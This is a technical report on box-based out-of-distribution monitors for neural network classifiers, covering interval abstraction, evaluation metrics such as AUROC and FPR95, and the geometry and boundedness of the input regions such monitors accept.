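# Box-based out-of-distribution monitoring of neural networks

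## Why a network needs a monitor, and where the box idea comes from

Box-based out-of-distribution monitoring checks, while a neural network is in use, whether a new input resembles the network's training data. Engineers first pass known data through the trained network and record the lowest and highest value of each of several internal quantities. These ranges form a box, which is a rectangle for two quantities and a hyperrectangle for more. For each new input, a small program compares the same quantities with the recorded ranges and raises a warning if any of them falls outside. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes.

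Classifiers need a monitor because they cannot reject an input. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) point out in *Outside the Box* that a classifier must by definition output one of the classes it was trained on. For example, a network trained on handwritten digits outputs a digit even when given a photograph of a shoe.

### A network small enough to work by hand

In the slides for their talk, Henzinger and colleagues use a small network that takes two numbers as input. It has a hidden layer of two neurons and an output layer of two more, one for each class (A and B). Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a fixed weight, set during training, and adds up the results. Most networks also add a constant, which this one leaves out.

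For the input (0.5, 0.6), the first hidden neuron computes −0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.38, and the second computes 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.51. These sums are the neurons' pre-activations. Each sum then goes through a nonlinear function, here the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the post-activation. Both sums are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. For the input (0.9, 0.2), the first neuron has a pre-activation of −0.02, so its post-activation is 0 and the neuron is off.

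The output layer combines 0.38 and 0.51 into 0.52 for class A and 0.446 for class B, so the network chooses A, the class with the larger value. The numbers between input and output, here the pair (0.38, 0.51), are the network's internal features. Real networks have many more. The larger of the two networks in the slides' experiments has 77,884 hidden neurons.

Classifiers usually convert their outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each output and divides each result by their total. Softmax would give class A about 52 percent for (0.5, 0.6). Multiplying that input by 100 multiplies every value in this network by 100, so the outputs become 52 and 44.6, and class A gets more than 99.9 percent. All the training inputs in the slides lie between 0 and 1, so the network assigns class A a much higher probability for an input far outside the training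 range than for an ordinary one.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that ReLU classifiers in general are almost always highly confident far from the training data. This happens because a ReLU network is an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) as long as the same neurons stay on. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) explains that as an input is scaled up, the network eventually reaches one affine function and stays there. The gap between the top two outputs then typically grows linearly with the scale, and softmax turns this growing gap into near certainty.

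*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) qualifies the theorem by noting that pixel values have a maximum, so no image can move arbitrarily far in this way. But a network can still be confidently wrong about images. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained a classifier on the handwritten digits of MNIST and gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. For about 4,000 of them, the network assigned some digit a probability between 0.95 and 1.

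Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that correctly classified inputs tend to receive a higher top probability than misclassified or out-of-distribution ones. A threshold on that probability became the field's baseline, but it would have to be above 95 percent to catch those 4,000 garments.

### What a monitor can do

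Some researchers address the problem during training. Hein and colleagues train the network to give low confidence far from its data, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* adds an extra class that the network predicts there. Box monitors, by contrast, are post-hoc methods, which attach a scoring rule to an already trained model without retraining it or changing its architecture (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*). Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *OpenOOD* that post-hoc methods plug into existing systems and suit many kinds of network.

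In Henzinger and colleagues' design, the monitor runs in parallel with the network. It reads chosen internal features as the network computes them, then either lets the predicted class through or replaces it with a "do not know" warning. The monitor tests only whether the network's internal values resemble those it produced on known data. It cannot check whether the class is right. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan stress that a perception system has no ground truth while it runs; if a car's network misses a pedestrian, there is no correct label to compare with.

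How a warning is used depends on the system around it. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) suggest that a vehicle could use warnings when it combines the network's output with data from other sensors. They also point out that frequent warnings are a sign to developers that conditions have drifted from the training data.

### Out-of-distribution inputs, near and far

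An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution of the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. This definition is hard to apply, and Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan remark in a footnote that machine learning defines the concept ambiguously. Benchmarks stipulate which data count as OOD. OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for OOD detectors, takes one image collection as in-distribution and draws its OOD images from collections with different classes.

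*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sorts the OOD collections into near-OOD data, which closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD data, which resemble them only remotely. For CIFAR-10, a training set of small photographs of ten kinds of things such as airplanes, birds and trucks, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show specific objects. The far-OOD sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

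The labels "near-OOD" and "far-OOD" mean something different on ImageNet. Its thousand classes are so varied that the OOD datasets can't be clearly ordered by content, so Zhang and colleagues grouped them by how well existing detectors performed on them. Later reports that detectors perform worse on near-OOD data for ImageNet therefore partly reflect how the groups were chosen.

OpenOOD's labels also don't always match what a box measures. The benchmark treats a blurred photograph of a dog as in-distribution if "dog" is a known class, even if the blur drives internal features well beyond their recorded ranges. Its "full-spectrum" tests include such pictures and count a warning on them as an error, though an engineer might want that warning.

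### Counting the errors

A monitor raises a false alarm when it warns about an input it should have accepted, and it makes a miss when it accepts an input it should have flagged. Many detectors give each input a score, higher for stranger inputs, and warn when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and two measures summarise this trade-off.

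AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of OOD inputs the monitor flags against the share of in-distribution inputs it flags, at every possible threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. Random scores give an AUROC of 50 percent, and perfect separation gives 100 percent.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95 percent. It is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 95 percent of the OOD inputs. A lower FPR95 is better.

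This reading of FPR95 treats OOD inputs as positive. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) found in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that the literature is split on this choice. In OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues counted in-distribution inputs as positive in the first version, but Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive in version 1.5. Swapping the roles does not change AUROC, but it makes FPR95 the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95 percent of in-distribution ones. One simulated detector in the paper by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, with an AUROC of about 85 percent, has an FPR95 of 46 percent on the first reading and 80 percent on the second. From here on, this report follows version 1.5, so an OOD input is a positive case and a warning is a positive result.

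Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also object that evaluators using FPR95 usually set a new threshold for each OOD dataset. A deployed monitor has one threshold, which someone has to choose before any OOD inputs arrive.

### From program analysis to boxes

The box idea comes from program analysis. In 1976 the computer scientists Patrick and Radhia Cousot published "Static determination of dynamic properties of programs", on how to establish facts about a program without running it on every input. Their interval abstraction replaces the set of values a variable can take with the interval from the lowest to the highest. If a variable can take the values 1, 2 and 7, the interval runs from 1 to 7. Storing the interval takes only two numbers, and it includes every value the variable can take, but it also includes others, such as 5. We can therefore conclude from the interval that the variable never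 equals 9, but not whether it ever equals 5.

This asymmetry also applies to a monitor, but in a weaker form. A program analyst derives the interval from the code, so it covers every possible run, whereas a monitor's interval comes from recorded data and covers only those records. A value outside the monitor's interval differs from every recorded value, but it may still be ordinary.

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka had earlier used a coarser record than intervals. They run the training data through the trained network again and record only whether each neuron in a ReLU layer near the output is on or off. For example, the values 0.1, 0, 2.1, −1.5 and 3.3 become the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. For each class, they store the patterns produced by its correctly classified training images. An input triggers a warning if its pattern is not in the set stored for its predicted class.

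Ordinary inputs often produce a slightly new pattern, so the monitor also accepts any pattern within a chosen Hamming distance of a recorded one, meaning that the two differ in at most that many positions. On held-out MNIST digits, the monitor flagged 7.66 percent of images when it accepted only recorded patterns and 0.6 percent at a distance of two. The network had misclassified nearly a third of the images flagged at a distance of two, compared with 1.19 percent of all the images. For a traffic-sign network monitored only on the stop-sign class, the flagged share fell from 32.92 percent to 4.58 percent at a distance of three, and the network had misclassified more than half of the images flagged at that distance.

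The set of patterns is hard to store because a layer of 40 neurons has more than a trillion possible patterns, and allowing a Hamming distance of up to two expands each recorded pattern into 821. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka store the set as a binary decision diagram, a graph that encodes a Boolean formula that is true for exactly the admitted patterns. Looking up a pattern is quick, but the graph can become very large, and they put the practical limit at around 200 neurons. In the traffic-sign network, they monitored only a quarter of an 84-neuron layer, choosing the neurons with the most influence on the output.

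Henzinger and colleagues ran out of memory, at 8 gigabytes, when they tried to build the Boolean monitor's formula for a layer of 84 neurons. The formula for a 40-neuron layer took 48 seconds to build. Boxes for four layers took 8 seconds, but the 8 seconds exclude the earlier step of grouping the training points, which took about 159 seconds. The running times are a more informative comparison. The Boolean monitor took 17 seconds to check 10,000 test images, and the boxes took 2. The decision diagram accounts for most of the Boolean monitor's time and memory use, and Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe later work that stores the patterns as plain arrays on graphics processors instead.

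On/off patterns also discard the size of each neuron's value. In the napkin network, (0.5, 0.6) and (50, 60) switch on the same two neurons, so a Boolean monitor cannot tell them apart. Henzinger and colleagues replaced each bit with a range of values. Together, the ranges form a box. Their four training inputs for class A give values from 0.30 to 0.52 in the first hidden neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 in the second. The new input (0.3, 0.7) produces 0.50 and 0.51, which are inside the box, so the monitor accepts it. The input (0.2, 0.3) produces 0.20 and 0.24 and sets off a warning, although the network still outputs class A with both neurons on. The input (50, 60) produces 38 and 51, far outside the box.

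A box needs only two numbers per neuron, regardless of the training set's size, and works with any activation function. According to Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, a second group independently came up with ranges at about the same time. That group wanted to prove safety properties of perception networks and needed an assumption about internal values that a monitor could check. The on/off and range monitors are closely related. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) uses several bits per neuron to record which interval its value falls in. With cut points at the recorded minimum and maximum, this reproduces the range monitor.

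Unlike the Boolean monitor's set of patterns, a single box doesn't record which neurons were on together. It accepts any combination of values as long as each lies within its own range.

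## The accepted region: the inputs that map into the box

The monitor warns about an input when its feature values fall outside the box. To find which inputs it accepts, we have to work backward through the network from the box to all the inputs that map into it. These inputs can form a region shaped quite unlike a box, and parts of that region can lie far from any training input.

### Definition

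Let D be the finite set of known inputs used to fit the monitor. Let φ be the feature map, the function that takes an input x to the d numbers φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on that the monitor watches. Yahiaoui and colleagues define the box as a product of intervals, one for each feature:

B(D,φ) = ∏ⱼ [min φⱼ(x), max φⱼ(x)], with each minimum and maximum taken over the inputs x in D.

The accepted region is the set of inputs whose features lie in the box:

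R(D,φ) = {x : φ(x) ∈ B(D,φ)}.

The accepted region R is the preimage of the box B under φ. B has the same simple shape for every monitor, so the shape of R depends on φ.

The features can also be computed without a network. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a vision-based landing system that computes four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and checks each one against an interval learnt from data. These intervals form a four-dimensional box. Another box monitor in the same system uses an intermediate layer of the network.

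Monitors for classifiers usually keep separate boxes for each class. Henzinger and colleagues accept an input only if its features lie in a box belonging to the class that the network predicts. Yahiaoui and colleagues define a global accepted region as the union over all classes. This region is a little larger because it also includes inputs whose features lie in the "cat" box when the network predicts "dog". The rest of this section describes the region for a single box. A monitor with several boxes accepts the union of their regions.

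### Four points in the plane

Suppose a network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and its first layer has two neurons with pre-activations x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The training set has four inputs.

| Training input | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Values after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | (3, 1) |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | (2, 2) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | (1, 0) |

A monitor on the pre-activations records the box [1, 3] × [−1, 2]. It accepts an input when 1 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3 and −1 ≤ x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2. If the sum is s and the difference is t, then x₁ = (s + t)/2 and x₂ = (s − t)/2, so the corners of the box correspond to the inputs (0, 1), (1.5, −0.5), (2.5, 0.5) and (1, 2). The accepted region is the rectangle with these vertices. Its sides are at 45 degrees to the axes, and its area is 3.

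Only one vertex, (0, 1), is a training input. The vertex (1, 2) has the features (3, −1), which combine the largest recorded sum with the smallest recorded difference. No training input has both, but the monitor accepts (1, 2) because it checks each feature separately.

A monitor applied directly to x₁ and x₂ would record [0, 2] × [0, 1]. That region is an upright rectangle with area 2, and it excludes (1, 2). The same four inputs therefore give different accepted regions under different feature maps.

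### Properties that hold for any features

Every input in D lies in R, because each of its feature values is between the recorded minimum and maximum. Henzinger and colleagues state this as their first proposition. They fit the box without the training images that the network misclassifies, so those images can still cause warnings. The landing system's intervals run between quantiles, so if these cut off the extremes of the data, the monitor flags some of its own training images.

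Adding training data never shrinks R, because a new input can only lower a minimum, raise a maximum or leave the bounds unchanged. Adding (1, 2) to the four training inputs changes nothing, since its features already lie in the box. Adding (3, 0), with features (3, 3), raises the upper bound of the second interval from 2 to 3. One corrupted training image can widen a box in the same way, and adding good data will not narrow it again. This assumes a fixed φ and a single box. Retraining the network changes φ, and regrouping the data into several boxes can shrink R.

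Adding features can only shrink R, because an accepted input has to satisfy the old intervals and the new ones. Henzinger and colleagues tried every combination of the last three hidden layers of an MNIST network. Monitoring more layers produced more warnings, and most of the extra warnings were correct. They gave each layer its own monitor and accepted an input only if every monitor accepted it. With one box per class, a single box over all the layers would accept the same inputs, so the two designs differ only when a class has several boxes.

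Fitting a box to m points with d features takes O(dm) time, since the program compares each value once with the current minimum and maximum. It can read the points one at a time without storing them. Checking an input takes O(d) time.

Multiplying a feature by ten or adding a constant to it doesn't change R, because the feature's interval changes in the same way. A first-layer neuron's bias therefore has no effect on R when the box is on the neuron's pre-activation. R also stays the same if we apply any other strictly increasing function to a feature. Mixing features can change R, however, as the change from (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) showed.

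### Ellipsoids, neighbours and octagons

Other detectors enclose the training features in other shapes. The Mahalanobis method computes the mean μ of each class's features and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes. It scores a feature vector z by its distance from the nearest mean, where the squared distance is (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ). A threshold on this distance gives an ellipsoid around each mean. Nearest-neighbour methods store the training features and measure the distance from z to the closest one, or to the k-th closest. A threshold on the distance to the closest one gives a union of balls centred on the training features.

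To compare the three shapes on the four training inputs, we use the pre-activations as features and treat the inputs as one class. The mean is (1.75, 0.75). We set the threshold on squared Mahalanobis distance to 2.6, the largest value for any training input, and the nearest-neighbour radius to 1.

| New input | Features | Box | Ellipse | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (3, −1) | accepts | flags (squared distance 9.4) | flags (distance 2) |
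| (2.4, 0) | (2.4, 2.4) | flags | accepts (squared distance 2.3) | accepts (distance 0.57) |

The two features tend to rise together in the training data. The ellipse, unlike a box, can tilt to follow this trend, so it leaves out (1, 2), where one feature is high and the other low. The ellipse and the balls also extend slightly past the recorded values, so both accept (2.4, 0), but the box flags that point because its second feature is above 2. Four points are too few to show which behaviour is better.

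Yahiaoui and colleagues describe boxes as a middle ground between the Mahalanobis method and nearest neighbours. The Mahalanobis method is compact, but it assumes that each class's features are roughly Gaussian with a similar covariance, which may not hold deep in a network. Nearest neighbours can follow any shape, but they require storing and searching a set of training features. All three methods depend on the input only through φ(x), so each gives the same result for any two inputs with the same features.

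Henzinger and colleagues also tried balls and octagons. They found a single ball around a group of points too coarse, because its radius is the same in every direction but neurons have different ranges. An octagon is a box with extra limits on the sum and difference of each pair of features. In the four-point example, the first feature minus the second ranges from 0 to 2 in training but equals −1 at (1, 2), so an octagon would flag that input. Storage and checking time for octagons grow with the square of the number of features. On MNIST, octagons took 121 seconds and boxes took 2, and the boxes detected more novel inputs with fewer false alarms. But the boxes covered four layers and the octagons only one, so the experiment doesn't show which shape is better on the same features.

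### A softmax threshold is also a box

Henzinger and colleagues point out that the baseline detector, a threshold on the softmax probability, is a special case of a box. Its features are the network's output probabilities. The box for class k has the interval [α, 1] for the probability of k and (−∞, ∞) for every other class, so an input maps into it exactly when the network gives class k a probability of at least α. A person chooses α instead of fitting the box to data, so the box may exclude training inputs.

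In the small network from Henzinger and colleagues' slides, the box on the hidden layer accepts different inputs than a confidence threshold does. With two classes, a probability of 95 percent requires a gap of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, between the two outputs. The gap for the training input (0.5, 0.6) is only 0.074, so a 95 percent threshold flags it. Multiplying the input by 40 raises the gap to 2.96, so the threshold accepts (20, 24) and every larger multiple of it. The box accepts (0.5, 0.6) but flags (20, 24) and its larger multiples.

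The theorem by Hein and colleagues extends this to nearly all ReLU classifiers. For any α below 1, every point far enough along almost every ray from the origin maps into at least one of the softmax boxes.

### One convex piece for each activation region

We can describe the accepted region exactly for a box on hidden features of a ReLU network. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3. A polyhedron is an intersection of finitely many half-spaces. It is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. We use "polytope" to mean a bounded polyhedron, as in *The inverse problem for neural networks* (Forets and Schilling, 2023), although some papers use it for any polyhedron.

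An activation region is a set of inputs that turn on the same neurons, so the network is affine there. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) explains that these regions divide the input space into convex pieces.

Inside one activation region, the value of each monitored neuron has the form a·x + c, so its interval [l, u] becomes two linear inequalities, l ≤ a·x + c and a·x + c ≤ u. The inequalities for all monitored neurons, together with those that define the activation region, describe a convex polyhedron, which may be empty. The accepted region is the union of these polyhedra over all activation regions.

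In the example, suppose the monitor also tracks a second-layer neuron that computes h₁ − h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the first layer's outputs after ReLU. This new feature equals 0, 2, 0 and 1 on the four training inputs, so its interval is [0, 2]. Within the tilted rectangle, x₁ + x₂ is always positive, so the first neuron in the first layer is always on. The other neuron in that layer is on only when x₁ > x₂.

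- Where x₁ > x₂, the new feature equals (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, so the new interval adds 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1. This leaves a hexagon with area 1.5.
- Where x₁ ≤ x₂, h₂ is 0 and the new feature equals x₁ + x₂, which now has to be at most 2. This leaves a small square with area 0.5.

The two pieces meet along the line from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1). Their union has a dent at (1, 1), so the accepted region is no longer convex. The new feature reduces the accepted area from 3 to 2, and the monitor now flags (1, 2).

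Yahiaoui and colleagues bound the number of pieces for a monitor that checks the pre-activation of every hidden neuron. A neuron is on for every accepted input if its interval lies entirely above zero, and always off if the interval has no positive values. It can be on for some accepted inputs and off for others only if its interval straddles zero (l < 0 < u). If n intervals straddle zero, there are at most 2ⁿ combinations of states, and each gives at most one convex polyhedron. In the example, only x₁ − x₂ straddles zero, so there are at most two pieces. If all the training inputs lie in the same activation region, no interval straddles zero and the accepted region is a single convex polyhedron.

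The bound grows very quickly, exceeding a million pieces at 20 straddling intervals. In practice there are probably far fewer. Yahiaoui and colleagues cite Boris Hanin and David Rolnick, who observed that the number of activation regions in typical networks grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. The bound fails if the monitor leaves out some hidden neurons, because the box then doesn't directly limit their states. Forets and Schilling give a general worst case on the order of 2ᵏⁿ pieces for a network with k layers of n ReLU neurons.

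### When the accepted region is bounded

If the accepted region is unbounded, the monitor accepts inputs arbitrarily far from the training data. For an input x, the first layer's pre-activations are Wx + b, where W is the weight matrix, with one row for each neuron and one column for each input coordinate, and b is the vector of biases. Yahiaoui and colleagues prove that the accepted region of a box on these pre-activations is bounded exactly when W has full column rank, which means that Wv = 0 only for v = 0.

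Suppose first that W does not have full column rank, so Wv = 0 for some nonzero v. Let x₀ be any accepted input, such as a training input. Then W(x₀ + tv) + b = Wx₀ + b for every real number t. The features are the same along the entire line through x₀ in the direction v, so the monitor accepts every point on it.

Suppose that W has full column rank. Its smallest singular value σ is then positive, and the length of Wx is at least σ times the length of x. Let M be the largest absolute value among the interval endpoints after subtracting each neuron's bias from its own endpoints. For every accepted input x, each entry of Wx has absolute value at most M. With N neurons, the length of Wx is therefore at most M√N, so the length of x is at most M√N/σ.

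In the four-point example, both singular values are √2, M is 3 and N is 2, so every accepted input lies within 3 of the origin. The farthest vertex, (2.5, 0.5), is about 2.55 away.

The criterion still holds if the monitor uses later layers in addition to all the first-layer pre-activations. Extra features can only shrink the accepted region, so a bounded region stays bounded. If Wv = 0, moving along v leaves the first layer and everything computed from it unchanged.

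Full column rank requires the first layer to have at least as many neurons as there are input coordinates. Yahiaoui and colleagues say this full-rank condition is almost always true because the first layer often has far more neurons than that. This is plausible for networks with a few sensor inputs, but networks for images can have too few neurons. In *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (2018), Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues studied a network with 100 first-layer neurons. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so it can change in at least 684 independent directions without affecting that layer. They altered a picture of a 3 to look like a 6 and like a 4 without changing any first-layer output. A monitor that uses those outputs, or anything the network computes from them, must give the same result for all three pictures.

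For images, a region that fails the rank condition extends to the limits on pixel values. It can contain pictures with quite different content, as Behrmann and colleagues' example of a 6 and a 4 shows.

### The same box after ReLU

Henzinger and colleagues monitor post-activations, and Yahiaoui and colleagues monitor pre-activations in fully connected networks. The difference matters because ReLU maps every negative number to zero. Suppose a neuron's recorded pre-activations range from l to u. A box on its post-activations then constrains a new pre-activation z as follows.

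| Recorded pre-activations | Interval after ReLU | Values of z that pass |
|---|---|---|
| all positive (0 < l) | [l, u] | l ≤ z ≤ u |
| some positive, some not (l ≤ 0 < u) | [0, u] | z ≤ u |
| none positive (u ≤ 0) | [0, 0] | z ≤ 0 |

If the neuron was off for any training input, the lower limit disappears. The post-activation region therefore always contains the pre-activation region for the same neurons, and it can be much larger.

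In the four-point example, the post-activation box is [1, 3] × [0, 2], so the monitor accepts inputs with 1 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2. This region is a strip that extends infinitely towards the upper left. For example, the monitor accepts the input (−100, 102), because its pre-activations are 2 and −202 and its post-activations are 2 and 0. The region is unbounded even though the weight matrix has full column rank, so the criterion for pre-activations doesn't carry over to post-activations.

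Behrmann and colleagues studied which inputs give the same output of a ReLU layer as a given input, and their argument also works for a box. An input can move forever in a direction v without leaving the region only if v doesn't change the pre-activation of any neuron that was on throughout training and doesn't increase the pre-activation of any other neuron. The region is bounded exactly when no nonzero v meets these conditions. In the example, v = (−1, 1) meets them because it leaves x₁ + x₂ unchanged and lowers x₁ − x₂. A third neuron that computes x₂ − x₁ would close the strip. Its post-activations in training are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so its interval adds the condition x₂ − x₁ ≤ 1 and restores the original rectangle.

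Behrmann and colleagues also tested a wide layer, with 3,500 neurons for MNIST's 784 pixels. When at least 784 neurons were on for a test image, their outputs determined the image. When fewer than 723 were on, the set of inputs with the same outputs was unbounded. Both cases occurred when 723 to 783 were on. If this set is unbounded for one training image, every box on those outputs that contains the image's features also accepts an unbounded set of inputs.

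Telling all inputs apart after ReLU takes a wider layer still, although one neuron per input dimension is enough before ReLU. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that a ReLU layer with fewer than two neurons per input dimension always gives some two inputs the same output. Two per dimension are enough if each neuron has a partner with the opposite weights, like x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. With random weights, the layer has to be wider. *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer* (Xie, 2026) proves that a large layer with independent Gaussian weights and no biases switches sharply from almost never separating all inputs to almost always doing so. The switch comes at between four and seven neurons per input dimension, and numerical estimates put it near 6.7. Keeping a box's region bounded only requires that every direction in input space raises at least one neuron's pre-ReLU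 value, which is possible with one more neuron than there are input dimensions.

### Monitors that watch only late layers

The boundedness result requires the monitored features to include the first-layer pre-activations, which most image monitors don't use. Henzinger and colleagues choose layers close to the output because they expect inputs of the same class to look similar there. When Yahiaoui and colleagues compare their method with others, they monitor the last one or two convolutional layers and the penultimate (next-to-last) layer. Their polytope theorem therefore doesn't cover the monitors in their own image experiments.

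Suppose the monitor in the four-point example checks only the second-layer feature h₁ − h₂, with the interval [0, 2]. For the input (1000, 0.5), h₁ is 1000.5 and h₂ is 999.5, so the feature is 1 and the monitor accepts the input. For (−100, −50), both first-layer neurons output 0, so the feature is 0 and the monitor also accepts.

The accepted region is a union of convex polyhedra, one for each activation region, but any of them may be unbounded. If the features equal Ax + c on an activation region, a nonempty piece is unbounded exactly when the activation region extends forever in some nonzero direction v with Av = 0. Such directions are likely for late layers because these often have fewer features than the input has coordinates. Yahiaoui and colleagues' CIFAR experiments use ResNet-18, whose penultimate layer has 512 features, while a CIFAR image has 3,072 coordinates. Within any activation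 region, at least 2,560 independent directions therefore leave all 512 features unchanged. Forets and Schilling note that for ReLU networks, even the preimage of a single point is in general a union of unbounded polyhedra.

### How distant inputs come to share features

Inputs can share features because moving in some direction leaves the features unchanged. A network can also map separate parts of the input space to the same values. Forets and Schilling trained a network with one input and two hidden layers of three neurons each to approximate x²/20 for inputs between −20 and 20. They then computed which inputs give outputs between 100 and 105, and found two separate intervals, from −80.88 to −77.35 and from 68.46 to 71.48.

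Suppose that a monitor watches only the output of the network with their published weights, and that all known inputs lie between 9 and 11. The recorded output range is about 4.26 to 6.15. The monitor then also accepts inputs from about −11.2 to −9.2, because the network produces similar outputs for a number and its negative. If the monitor also watches the first layer's pre-activations, it accepts exactly the inputs from 9 to 11.

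This network was trained to merge x and −x, since both have the same square. A classifier similarly has to give the same answer for many pictures of a dog. Researchers call this effect folding. *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) introduces a way to measure it using on/off patterns. According to Yahiaoui and colleagues, this work followed straight lines through the input space and found that the pattern sometimes became more similar to the starting pattern as the input moved farther away. Lewandowski, Heinzl and colleagues (2025) report in *The Space Between* that folding increases with depth in networks that generalise well. A better classifier may therefore bring more distant inputs together in the late layers that monitors usually watch.

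Experiments with model metamers show how different accepted inputs can look. A metamer is a synthetic input optimised until it produces the same values at a chosen layer as a real input. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues made metamers for image and sound networks. They tested more than a dozen image networks and asked people to sort the metamers into 16 classes, according to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025). People could still recognise some metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and people sorted them little better than chance. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, helped the most but did not close the gap between people and networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances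 Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms the result for late layers of single networks, but also finds that metamers matched to several networks at once can look natural.

If the features of a real image lie well inside a late-layer box, a close enough metamer lies inside it too, so the monitor accepts an input that looks like noise. But researchers have to search for metamers deliberately, and the experiments don't measure how often such inputs arise by accident. A late-layer metamer also may not match the image's features in earlier layers, so a monitor that includes those layers may flag it.

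Features computed directly from an image have the same weakness. Turning an image upside down barely changes its overall brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, so the landing system's box on these properties would accept an upside-down image of a runway.

### Normalised and summarised features

The geometry above applies when each feature is a neuron's value. For convolutional networks, Yahiaoui and colleagues use summaries instead. Each channel of a convolutional layer computes the same function at many positions in the image. For each channel, the monitor records the smallest and largest pre-activations and the fraction of positions where the pre-activation is positive. It then normalises each layer's list of minima, each layer's list of maxima and the penultimate layer's values, dividing each list by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares).

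Normalising keeps the proportions between features but discards their overall size. In the four-point example, the training features (1, 1) and (2, 2) both become about (0.71, 0.71), while (3, 1) becomes (0.95, 0.32) and (1, −1) becomes (0.71, −0.71). The new box is about [0.71, 0.95] × [−0.71, 0.71]. The accepted region is now unbounded, even though the weight matrix still has full column rank. It consists of two wedges that start at the origin, one between the directions of (1, 0) and (2, 1) and the other between those of (1, 2) and (0, 1). The monitor accepts (1000, 0), which has the same proportions as the training input (1, 0). It flags (1, 1), which lies in the middle of the training inputs, because its normalised features are (1, 0) and the first is above 0.95.

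With two features the edges of the wedges are straight, but with more features they are generally curved. The normalised j-th feature of a feature vector z is at most u when zⱼ ≤ u‖z‖, where ‖z‖ is the length of z. This length is the square root of the sum of all the squared features, so the boundary is part of a cone instead of a flat surface. Yahiaoui and colleagues acknowledge that normalising means the accepted region is no longer polyhedral, and that it makes the monitor less sensitive to inputs that differ mainly in magnitude. They normalise anyway because it tends to improve distance-based detectors on images.

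Channel summaries change the shape of the accepted region even without normalisation. The fraction of positive positions is constant within an activation region, so its interval either keeps the whole region or removes it. An upper limit on a channel's maximum is a set of linear inequalities, since every position has to stay below the limit. A lower limit on the maximum only requires one position to reach it, so the inputs that satisfy it form a union of half-spaces, which is generally not convex. A single activation region can then contain several separate accepted pieces.

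## What counts as in-distribution support

Yahiaoui and colleagues describe a box as an approximation of the in-distribution support in feature space, or at least of a high-density part of it. The full support and its high-density part can differ greatly, and people also use "in-distribution" in other senses. Whether a warning is a false alarm depends on which definition they use.

### Five meanings

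For a camera system that recognises road signs, the support of the input distribution is the smallest closed set of images that has probability one. An image belongs to the support, however rare it is, if every neighbourhood of it has positive probability. If the camera adds Gaussian noise to every pixel, every possible image lies in the support, so no image is OOD in the sense of lying outside the support.

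A high-density region, such as the smallest set that holds 99 percent of the probability, leaves out unlikely inputs. This region depends on how we measure the inputs. If a number is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, every value has the same density, but the number's square has its highest density near 0. Squaring therefore changes which inputs count as typical, although the support is still the interval from 0 to 1.

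The features φ(x) have a distribution too, with its own support. Every input in the input support has features in the feature support. But the network can give unrelated inputs the same features, so an input outside the input support can also have features in the feature support.

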